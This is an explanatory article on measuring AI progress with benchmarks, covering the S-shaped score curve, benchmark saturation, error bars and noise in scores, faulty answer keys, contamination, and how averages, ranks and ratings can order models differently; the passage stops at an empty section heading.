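# Measuring and modelling AI progress with benchmarks and capability indices

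## Benchmarks, scores and the first attempts to chart AI progress

Measuring AI progress means quantifying what AI systems can do and how fast that changes. The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tasks can include school mathematics problems, doctoral-level science questions, bugs to fix in real software or errands to run on a computer desktop. Companies quote the results when they release a model, and policymakers use them. But each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, and models soon become too capable for it, so tracking progress over many years requires combining several benchmarks. Researchers have studied how to do this quantitatively for little more than a decade.

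### How a benchmark yields a score

In the simplest case, the score is the share of tasks that a model gets right. An evaluator gives every model the same questions, checks the replies against an answer key and reports a percentage. For coding tasks, automatic tests replace the answer key. Some evaluations have no key. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes one such evaluation, the Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' replies to the same request and vote for the better one without knowing which model wrote which. The site turns thousands of votes into ratings like those of chess players.

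Percentage scores have a floor and a ceiling. A model that guesses at random on a test with four options per question gets 25% on average, so a score of 25% is no better than guessing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that errors in a benchmark can keep even an excellent model below 100%. It is hard to say how far below. Stanford HAI gives rates of invalid questions from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. However, its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the fifty questions that a screening method ranks as most suspect. If the label has that meaning here, the 42% does not describe GSM8K as a whole, where the error rate is probably far lower.

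The most important models for charting progress are frontier models, which were the most capable, or close to it, when they were released. GPT-4 counts as a frontier model because it led the field in March 2023, regardless of how it compares with later models. A trend through frontier models tracks the best system available at each date and leaves out the many smaller, cheaper models released alongside them.

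### The S-shaped curve

The tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty. A very weak model solves none of them except by luck. Better models pick up the easy tasks, then the bulk in the middle, then the few hardest, and after that there is nothing left to gain. Ho and colleagues get to the same shape from a plainer starting point. They assume that the score rises in a straight line with capability except where the benchmark is too hard or too easy, and then they round off the two corners, because in practice the change is gradual. Real scores, plotted against time or against the computing power spent on training, do look roughly like this. The usual formula is the logistic function:

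score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = slope × (capability − difficulty)

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the capability at which a model scores halfway between the benchmark's floor and ceiling, which is 50% when those are 0% and 100%. The slope reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores rise steeply as models reach that level.

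| x | Score with a floor of 0% | Score with a floor of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.2% | 25.2% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 26.3% |
| −2 | 11.9% | 33.9% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 91.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

A percentage point therefore represents different amounts of improvement at different scores. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the score in the middle column by 38 points, while moving it from 4 to 6 raises it by less than 2. If models improved at a constant rate, their scores would stay near the floor, rise quickly and then level off. Neither the rise nor the levelling off would by itself be evidence that progress had sped up or slowed down.

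With a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, each extra unit of x multiplies the odds of success (tasks solved for every task failed) by about 2.718. A scale like this, on which equal steps represent equal multiplications, is called logarithmic. Researchers in this field routinely use logarithmic scales because quantities like training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) grow by factors of thousands or millions, a range too wide to show clearly on an ordinary chart. Anything that grows by the same factor every year appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

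Growth of that kind also has a constant doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, it doubles every ln 2 / ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Ho and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks frontier models can handle, measured in human working time, grows about 7.6-fold a year, which means it doubles every 0.693 / 2.03 = 0.34 years, or roughly four months. Modest differences in doubling time have large effects over long periods. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, while one that doubles every six months grows about a millionfold.

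### Why one benchmark cannot cover a decade

Suppose that frontier models gain two units of x a year on a test with a floor of 0%, starting at −10 and reaching +10 ten years later. Their scores climb from 10% to 90% in 2.2 years. The models fail nearly everything for almost four years before that and solve nearly everything for almost four years afterwards, so the test is only useful for telling better models from worse ones during the 2.2 years in between.

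A benchmark can hide differences between models that score near the bottom or top of its scale. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. At the top end, OpenAI's much later o1 and o3 would both likely get near-perfect scores on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. A harder test can reveal differences between models near the top. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo scored one percentage point apart on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but Stanford HAI puts the gap at nine points on MMLU-Pro, a successor with ten answer options per question instead of four. By early 2026, however, the top fifteen models on MMLU-Pro all scored between 87% and just over 91%.

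A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen within a year or two. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the best model's score rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, a measure of how large a difference chance alone tends to produce. They converted this ratio, R, into an index, e^(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top five models become indistinguishable. They classed 29 of the 60 benchmarks as having high or very high saturation, meaning an index of 0.7 or higher.

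The "nearly half" figure depends on a debatable choice. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if a test with n questions had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. The index is 0.93 (very high saturation) when calculated with √1,000, or about 32, questions, but 0.09 (low) with all 1,000. When they repeated their analysis with full test sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. Most of the others moved only to a neighbouring band, and the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the "nearly half" count. The index also ignores how high the scores are. It is high even when five models do equally badly on a test, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation and admit is hard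 to tell from saturation in practice.

A sound benchmark can saturate simply because models have mastered its tasks. Whatever the cause, a saturated benchmark stops recording improvement, which limits its use for drawing trend lines.

### The first attempts, 2015 to 2020

In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) complained that people arguing about mass unemployment or runaway machine intelligence rarely stated their claims about the pace of AI precisely enough for anyone to test the assumptions or extrapolate from them. Forecasters mostly asked when "human-level AI" would arrive, which was an awkward target because machines already far outperformed people at some things. Existing evaluations were "static" because they recorded a system's current performance but not how the field had reached it or how one benchmark related to another.

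Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, proposed a model of AI progress that included hardware, software, human input and the links between sub-fields. Hardware can raise performance directly, and it also lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner. Software in turn lets researchers use more hardware by spreading the work over many machines. Brundage cited Katja Grace's 2013 finding that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware in several domains. Human input included both the research effort behind new algorithms and the hand-tuning that a system needs before it performs well. A program that reaches a given level without expert tuning represents more progress than one that needs it. Good results in separate sub-fields, such as vision and language, do not guarantee that anyone can combine them in one system, so the model would need terms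 for abilities that help or hinder each other.

All this remained a sketch, with no fitted equations or dataset. Brundage later made dated predictions instead, including some about scores on Atari video games. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) reported a Brier score of 0.22. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question earns 0.25. The result was barely better than chance, but the forecasts did best on familiar topics and where there were numbers to extrapolate.

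In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, opened a public catalogue of AI benchmark scores because, it said, there was no good single place to look up the state of the art. It wanted to know which kinds of AI it should start to engage with on legal, political and safety grounds. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) sorted the material into problems (recognising what is in a picture), metrics for each problem (accuracy on a particular image collection) and measurements (the score of one system at one time). They merged earlier collections on computer vision, speech recognition and chess with results from research papers, and plotted the scores for each test separately. Several problems, many of them related to safety, had no metric.

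The catalogue had no combined score. The closest thing was an entry under general ability, which required a single system able to solve every other solved problem on the page. Eckersley and Nasser marked it unsolved. The project was active only during 2017, and its page is now marked as an archive. *sota extractor*, a tool from the website Papers with Code, includes a routine for importing the catalogue's data. According to Coursera, that site grew to about 1,500 leaderboards before it shut down in July 2025. Niels (2026) announced in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* that a member of Hugging Face's open-source team had revived it in May 2026.

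The AI Index, which also dates from 2017, had a wider scope. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017) compared it to gross domestic product and the S&P 500 stock index. Yoav Shoham, the computer scientist who conceived it, said of debates about AI that "we are flying blind". The comparison with GDP was generous, because GDP is a single figure and the first edition tracked at least 18 separate measures. These included papers, course enrolments, start-ups and job openings, as well as technical results in vision, speech and question-answering. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) did include one composite, the AI Vibrancy Index, but it combined trends in academia and industry to show how lively the field was rather than what the systems could do.

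The AI Index has lasted best of these early projects, with new editions in most years. Its 2026 edition still draws a separate line for each benchmark. Stanford HAI expresses each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline for that task, so image recognition and software repair can share an axis. These percentages do not measure capability on a common scale, because matching people at labelling photographs and matching them at fixing software both count as 100%.

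By 2020 the modelling that Brundage had called for was still mostly missing. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, called it "an ambitious goal that has seen few efforts", and could cite little beyond Brundage's proposal and some simple extrapolations, such as one of training compute. They built a research agenda from expert opinion and did not combine benchmark scores. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts first answer separately and then rate a summary of all the answers. Of the 32 experts they approached, 15 took part and 12 completed the ratings, on scales from 1 to 5.

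The experts rated how to validate forecasts as the most important question, at 4.62. How to model AI progress scored 3.76 for importance, slightly below average, and was also below average for feasibility. The list of methods included item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Only two experts rated it, giving it 4.5 for feasibility and 3 for importance. Later attempts to put models and benchmarks on one scale drew on the same idea. Individual scores from so few raters mean little, but they suggest that a common scale was far from being a main focus at the time.

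### From scores to a forecast

The 2020 agenda by Gruetzemacher and colleagues cites a chess forecast as a success. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Most of AI lacks an equivalent of chess's Elo ratings, which rise and fall with results against other rated players. Elo has no maximum score, and it can place a program from 1965 and one from 1995 on the same scale even though they never played each other.

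Elsewhere in AI, researchers have to build that scale before they can extend a trend. They need scores from many benchmarks, easy and hard, with enough models tested on more than one to connect the old tests to the new. A statistical model can use these overlaps to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, in shared units. Researchers then decide which models count as frontier models and what shape of line to fit through them. To make a forecast, they extend the line and convert the result into something recognisable, such as an expected score or a length of task. Ho and colleagues carried out all these steps in 2025, and the research group Epoch AI applies their approach to continuously updated data in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Errors in each step carry into the next. For example, a wrong ceiling on one benchmark distorts its estimated difficulty, then the estimated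 capabilities of the models tested on it, then the slope of the trend, and finally the date in the forecast.

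## How much noise a single benchmark score carries

A benchmark score can contain both random and systematic error. Random error comes from which questions the test's creators happened to include and which of several possible answers the model happened to give, and it shrinks with more data. Systematic error pushes the score in the same direction every time. For example, if the answer key is wrong on some questions, a model that answers them correctly loses those points however often an evaluator repeats the test.

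### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that researchers reported the highest number as the best and rarely tested whether the lead could be chance. Evan Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, borrowed the remedy from other sciences. The method treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an imaginary, unlimited pool of similar questions. What matters is how the model would do on the whole pool, and the standard error shows how far a score typically strays from that. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is:

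standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score will contain the pool-wide average about 95% of the time.

GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions with four options each. A model that scores 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from 74% to 86%. With 30 questions, about as many as in one year of the American school mathematics contest AIME, the same score has a standard error of 7.3 points and a range of 66% to 94%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

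The formula gives smaller errors near 0% and 100%. On 198 questions, the standard error is 3.6 points at a score of 50% and 1.5 points at 95%. But near the top of the S-shaped curve, a small error in the score corresponds to a large error in capability. In units of x from the logistic formula, with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, the standard error is 1/√(np(1 − p)). This is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.33 at 95%, so the capability estimate is less than half as precise at the higher score.

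### Related questions and repeated runs

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between results within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error for an Anthropic model was three times the simple one, so the test provides about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. The correction nearly doubled the error on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but increased it by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

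Language models can also give different answers to the same question on different runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise, and calls the variation from which questions happen to be in the test data noise. The total variance (squared standard error) is the sum of the variances from these two sources. Averaging several runs of the test reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chance of success on each question is spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging two runs instead of using one cuts the total variance by a third, averaging four cuts it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

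Epoch AI ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Treating the 3,168 answers as independent would have wrongly given an error of 0.9 points. Another mistake is to report only how much the score varies from run to run, which leaves out data noise. Wang finds this mistake in the published error bars of Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents that work through a computer's command line.

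Miller advises against reducing prediction noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Suppose that a model's chance of getting a true-or-false question right is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every question becomes a certain pass or a certain fail. This removes the prediction noise but triples the variance from data noise, leaving the total for a single run the same. Wang found a similar pattern in results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Most of the noise was data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total barely changed. The lower setting is worse because averaging over more runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

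### Comparing two models

Most readers of a benchmark want to know which of two models is better. If the models took different tests, the variances of their scores add up, and the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 times that of one score. If they answered the same questions, an evaluator can subtract one model's result from the other's on each question and work with the differences:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

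The covariance is positive when the models tend to get the same questions wrong. An unusually hard set of questions then lowers both scores and has little effect on the gap between them. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and settings and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one model's score. The table applies this rule to models that score around 80%, with one run each.

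| Questions | Standard error of one score | Gap needed for significance, unpaired | Gap needed, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 points | 20.2 points | 14.3 points |
| 198 | 2.8 points | 7.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |

Pairing helps more when combined with repeated runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to be significant. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, as does averaging over repeated runs alone. With both, a gap of 2 to 4 points is enough. Wang found that prediction noise usually makes up most of the noise left after pairing, which is why the extra runs help so much.

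These corrections can also show that an apparent lead may be noise. In a hypothetical example from Miller, two models score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM. Under the simple formula, the gap is 2.1 standard errors, just enough to be statistically significant. After clustering and pairing, the 95% confidence interval for the second model's lead runs from −0.7 to +6.1 points, so the first model may be the better one.

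Many benchmarks have too few questions to reliably separate models with similar scores. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap four times out of five would take about 970 independent questions, under fairly favourable assumptions. Leading benchmarks for AI agents often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and Terminal-Bench has fewer than 100. Wang argues that the ordinary statistics apply once models pass some tasks and fail others, even if the tasks are too hard to pass by guessing. Wang grants that a single success would be convincing if the task were a famous open problem.

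Adding questions does not always help, though. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examined another source of chance variation, the changes in a model's score between versions saved near the end of training. One small model's scores on a science quiz varied by 1.7 points over its last 30 saved versions. The paper divided the spread of scores between models (the signal) by this variation (the noise). The ratio predicted fairly well whether a ranking of small models would hold for larger ones, but neither the signal nor the noise was much use alone. A subset of just 16 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the broad exam-style benchmark, had a better ratio than the full test.

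Heineman and colleagues suspected that faulty questions were part of the cause. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were also among the 20 with the worst ratios. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about seven, so this is weak evidence for their suspicion.

### Wrong answer keys and impossible tasks

Wrong answer keys are one reason a benchmark's real ceiling can be below 100%. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested twelve models on 5,406 MMLU questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could resolve 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in every one. But this method caught only 34 of the 85 errors that an earlier expert review had found.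 Together, the two lists contain 114 wrong keys, or about 2% of the questions.

Models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer key is wrong than it looks, and a human still has to check the disputed keys. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) covers three models on MMStar, a multiple-choice test about images. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% expected by chance.

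A few bad answer keys may hardly affect the ranking. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 medical questions, most of which had divided the leading models or been missed by all twelve models tested. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published keys, let 125 of Claude's objections stand. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the order only by breaking a tie between two DeepSeek models. Some rise was almost inevitable, since the audit concentrated on questions that models had missed. Among the 60 faulty questions that had divided the leading models, the auditor classed only 4 keys as wrong and 39 as ambiguous.

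Very hard tests are harder to check and can contain many more errors. Problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, can take a specialist hours or days. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch released a new version on 12 June, after human review, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

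Suppose a third of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and a model scores 60%. The logistic formula gives x = 0.4, a little above the middle of the curve, if we assume a ceiling of 100%. The true ceiling is 67%, which gives x = 2.2 and means the benchmark is close to saturation. An analyst who didn't know about the impossible tasks would underestimate the model and would probably mistake the coming plateau for a slowdown in AI.

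Faults in individual problems also matter on a small test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch found that its grader had mishandled one of the hardest problems and that the statement of another was faulty. After Epoch fixed them, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved both. The tier has about 50 problems, so two are worth about four percentage points.

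Scoring faults can also raise scores. The scoring rule of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty replies as successes.

### Guessing, leaked questions and answer formats

A model that knows the answer to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will average 55%. To correct for guessing, an evaluator can subtract the 25% floor and divide by the remaining 75%. The division also enlarges the random error by a third, so an error of 2.8 points on GPQA Diamond becomes 3.8. A guessing floor therefore makes a test less informative even when its value is known exactly.

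Some models score below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA Diamond. In Epoch AI's runs, Yi-34B-Chat and one Mistral model scored 15%, and another Mistral model scored 13%. These models often failed to give their answers in the required form, the word "Answer" followed by a letter, and Epoch's scoring gives no points for anything else. Training such a model to use that format would raise its score by 10 to 12 points, to the level of random guessing, without teaching it any science. The gain is probably much smaller for current frontier models, since they follow such instructions reliably.

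Contamination, the leak of test questions into training data, is harder to measure. If a model has memorised a random share c of the answers and would otherwise score p, its score becomes p + c(1 − p). Memorising a fifth of the answers raises a score of 60% to 68%, but a score of 90% only to 92%, so contamination raises weaker models' scores most and narrows the gaps. It can also hide errors in the answer key, because a model that has memorised the key will repeat them.

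Epoch AI is most worried about MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, because developers have trained many models on mathematics that may overlap with it. Epoch doesn't estimate how much any overlap affects scores. As a precaution, it blocks bots from its published logs and keeps nearly all FrontierMath problems private.

One check is to give models a new test of the same skill. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch's researchers did this with the strategy game Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old, and its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games in the original and 35% in the sequel, so prior knowledge cannot fully explain its success. But the sequel's hardest setting is easier. The best human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel. In odds (wins per loss), that is a 3.4-fold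 improvement for the humans and 2.6-fold for Astra. Knowing the original may have given Astra a small advantage there, but the human figures are too rough to be sure.

### Prompts, scaffolds and effort

A benchmark score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% for the same version. Both used the same questions, so chance in which questions were selected cannot explain the 10-point gap. Epoch attributes it to differences in settings, but says evaluators often don't disclose their prompt and temperature, which makes the cause hard to trace.

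Epoch's researchers later compared four popular software libraries for running benchmarks. The libraries used different prompts, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1, according to the technology news site The Decoder. One model's GPQA Diamond score varied from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. A single run scoring in that range has a standard error of 3 points, so some of the variation could be chance unless the researchers averaged many runs.

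The scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and works on a task, matters more on tests of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11%. The higher score reflects a real improvement in the whole system, but it is a mistake to credit the model with the difference.

Many recent models also let the user choose how long they reason before answering, and evaluators set their own limits. On FrontierMath, Epoch requires the model to submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A higher limit might raise the scores of models that use the extra tokens. But more effort doesn't guarantee success on any one problem. When Epoch retested the stronger models on the problem whose statement it had corrected, GPT-5.2 solved it at high effort but not at the higher "xhigh"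 setting.

### Epoch AI's benchmark reviews

In October 2026 Epoch AI began auditing other organisations' benchmarks as well. Its Benchmark Reviews aim to be a consistent source of information on benchmark quality (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The verdict on each benchmark is Verified, Flawed or not enough information.

The batch that Mantell and Stewart announced on 23 October covered eight benchmarks. One passed, three were flawed and four came with too little information to judge. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, especially if Epoch did not choose them at random. The four undecided cases are also a problem, because anyone who uses their scores has the same difficulty checking them.

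### Which errors averaging removes

Averaging benchmarks is a good way to reduce random error. If each of m benchmarks has an independent error of size s, their average has an error of s/√m. For example, averaging sixteen benchmarks with errors of 3 points each reduces the error to 0.75 points. Some systematic errors shrink in the same way. A faulty grader on one test is unrelated to an ambiguous question on another, and if such faults raise a model's scores about as often as they lower them, they largely cancel out.

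If all the benchmarks also share an error of size b, the error of their average becomes √(b² + s²/m). With b at 2 points and s at 3, the error is 3.6 points for one benchmark and 2.2 for the average of ten, and adding more benchmarks cannot bring it below 2.

An error that affects all models equally does not change the gaps between them, as the medical audit suggests for wrong answer keys, but it can still distort a trend over time. If developers get steadily better at training for test formats, scores will rise faster than ability on every benchmark that uses those formats.

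Errors that favour one developer also distort the ranking. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that developers report results selectively and that poor quality control can favour particular approaches, even unintentionally. Unequal access to a benchmark may cause such errors too. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. It could therefore have trained its models on problems that its competitors couldn't access, though this doesn't show that it did.

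Independent testing removes some of this bias. Epoch AI runs several benchmarks itself, with the same documented settings for every model. For other benchmarks, it takes scores from official leaderboards or primary sources and relies on the benchmarks' creators to verify them. Even with uniform settings, a prompt that happens to suit one company's models will favour them on every test that uses it.

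## Why averages, rankings and win rates disagree

Combining several benchmarks reduces random error, but different methods of combining them can rank the same models differently, even when every score is exactly right. Anyone who picks a method also decides, often without noticing, how much a point on one test is worth compared with a point on another. The made-up scores below show how much the ranking depends on that decision.

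| Model | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 | 4 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 15 |
| D | 50 | 30 | 10 |

A leads B by 15 points on the easy test and 20 on the medium one, but B leads by 16 on the hard test.

### Arithmetic, rescaled and geometric means

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of tests:

arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

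The mean puts A ahead, with 56.3 to B's 50. A one-point gain counts the same whether a model goes from 94 to 95 on the easy test or from 4 to 5 on the hard one. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, object that the mean therefore rewards progress more on tests where points are easier to gain.

An evaluator can instead rescale each test before averaging:

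rescaled score = 100 × (score − low) / (high − low)

The low and high values can be fixed, such as the guessing floor and the ceiling, or they can be the lowest and highest scores among the models compared, so that the weakest gets 0 and the strongest 100. In the second case, the spread of scores on each test determines how much a point on that test counts. Among the four models here, the 45 points between D and A on the easy test count for as much as the 16 points between A and B on the hard test, and B wins with 72.2 to A's 66.7. But if only A and B are compared, A wins with 66.7 to 33.3.

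The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the nth root:

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean counts equal ratios equally, so going from 4 to 8 counts as much as going from 40 to 80. B's score on the hard test is five times A's, which is enough to put B ahead, 43.1 to 29.9. Even C, at 33.0, beats A. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) suggest using the geometric mean in *The Benchmark Lottery* because an arithmetic mean can give extra weight to tests with more room for improvement.

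The geometric mean has its own problems. If the hard test has 50 questions, A got two right, and a lucky guess on one more would raise its geometric mean to 34.2, above C's. A zero on any test makes the mean zero. The ranking can also depend on whether we count successes or failures. A fails 5%, 30% and 96% of the questions, and B fails 20%, 50% and 80%. The geometric means of these failure rates are 24.3 for A and 43.1 for B. Lower is better here, so A now beats B. The arithmetic mean ranks them the same either way.

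### Ranks, win rates and ratings

Averaging ranks avoids the question of what a point is worth by assuming that one place in the ranking is worth the same on every test, whether the score gap is one point or fifty. With only two models, A comes first on two tests and second on one, for an average rank of 1.33 against B's 1.67. Adding C and D puts A last of four on the hard test and worsens its average rank to 2.00. B stays at 1.67 and takes the lead, although neither model's scores have changed.

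A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, across all opponents and tests:

win rate = wins / (number of tests × number of opponents)

Among the four models, A wins 6 of its 9 comparisons and B wins 7. With m models and no ties, the win rate equals (m − average rank) / (m − 1), so ranking by win rate always gives the same order as ranking by average rank. HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, ranks models by win rate.

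Elo ratings, which come from chess, also start from wins and losses. The ratings R of two players give the probability that one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In the Elo system, a lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. After each match, a player's rating changes by K × (result − P), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the player's predicted chance of winning, and K is usually 16 or 32. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same relation between ratings and probabilities, but fits all the ratings at once to the full set of results.

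If we treat each test as a match, A beats B on two of the three tests and leads by 120 rating points. When C and D are included, the best-fitting ratings put B 77 points ahead, which implies that A beats B only 39% of the time. A's losses to C and D on the hard test lower its rating below that of B, which beats both models on every test.

| Method | A and B alone | With C and D added |
|---|---|---|
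| Arithmetic mean | A 56.3, B 50.0 | No change |
| Mean rescaled to lowest and highest | A 66.7, B 33.3 | A 66.7, B 72.2 |
| Geometric mean | A 29.9, B 43.1 | No change |
| Average rank (lower is better) | A 1.33, B 1.67 | A 2.00, B 1.67 |
| Win rate | A 67%, B 33% | A 67%, B 78% |
| Bradley-Terry rating | A ahead by 120 | B ahead by 77 |

These ratings implicitly assume that a single number per player can explain all the results. That assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where all three moves get the same rating, so the ratings predict a coin toss for every pairing although one move always beats the other. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports a real case among programs that play the board game Go. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60%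 of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

### Arrow's impossibility theorem

The trouble with C and D is an instance of a general result about voting, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Zhang and Hardt apply it to benchmarks by treating the tests as voters and the models as candidates. With three or more models, no method that uses only each test's ranking can meet all of these conditions:

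- It produces a consistent overall ranking for every combination of rankings that the tests might give.
- If every test puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single test always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tests order those two models, and other models make no difference.

Economists call the last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, and average ranks and win rates violate it. A majority vote on each pair of models satisfies it, because if A beats B on two tests out of three, it does so whichever other models are included. But majority votes can form a cycle. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared models on accuracy, speed and brevity in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

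The researchers found such circles in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. That number probably overstates the problem for ordinary capability indices, because the criteria included speed and brevity, which often conflict with accuracy, and because the researchers searched many combinations of models and criteria for each subject. When they used average ranks instead of majority votes, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

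Arrow's theorem assumes that a method must handle every possible combination of rankings, but real tests may not produce the combinations that cause problems. Majority votes never produce a cycle if the rankings are "single-peaked", meaning that the models can be placed along a line so that each test ranks one model first and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The example meets this condition with the models in the order A, B, C, D. The easy and medium tests rank A first, the hard test ranks B first, and majority votes give the ranking A, B, C, D. In 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and criteria that Gordienko and colleagues tried, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects.

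The theorem applies only to methods that use ranks. It doesn't apply to arithmetic and geometric means of raw scores, because each model's mean depends only on its own results and doesn't change when other models are added. However, these means require an assumption about how much points on different tests are worth. Some methods that use scores are still affected by added models. Adding C and D reversed the order given by the rescaled mean, because they changed the lowest score on two of the tests.

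### Diversity against stability

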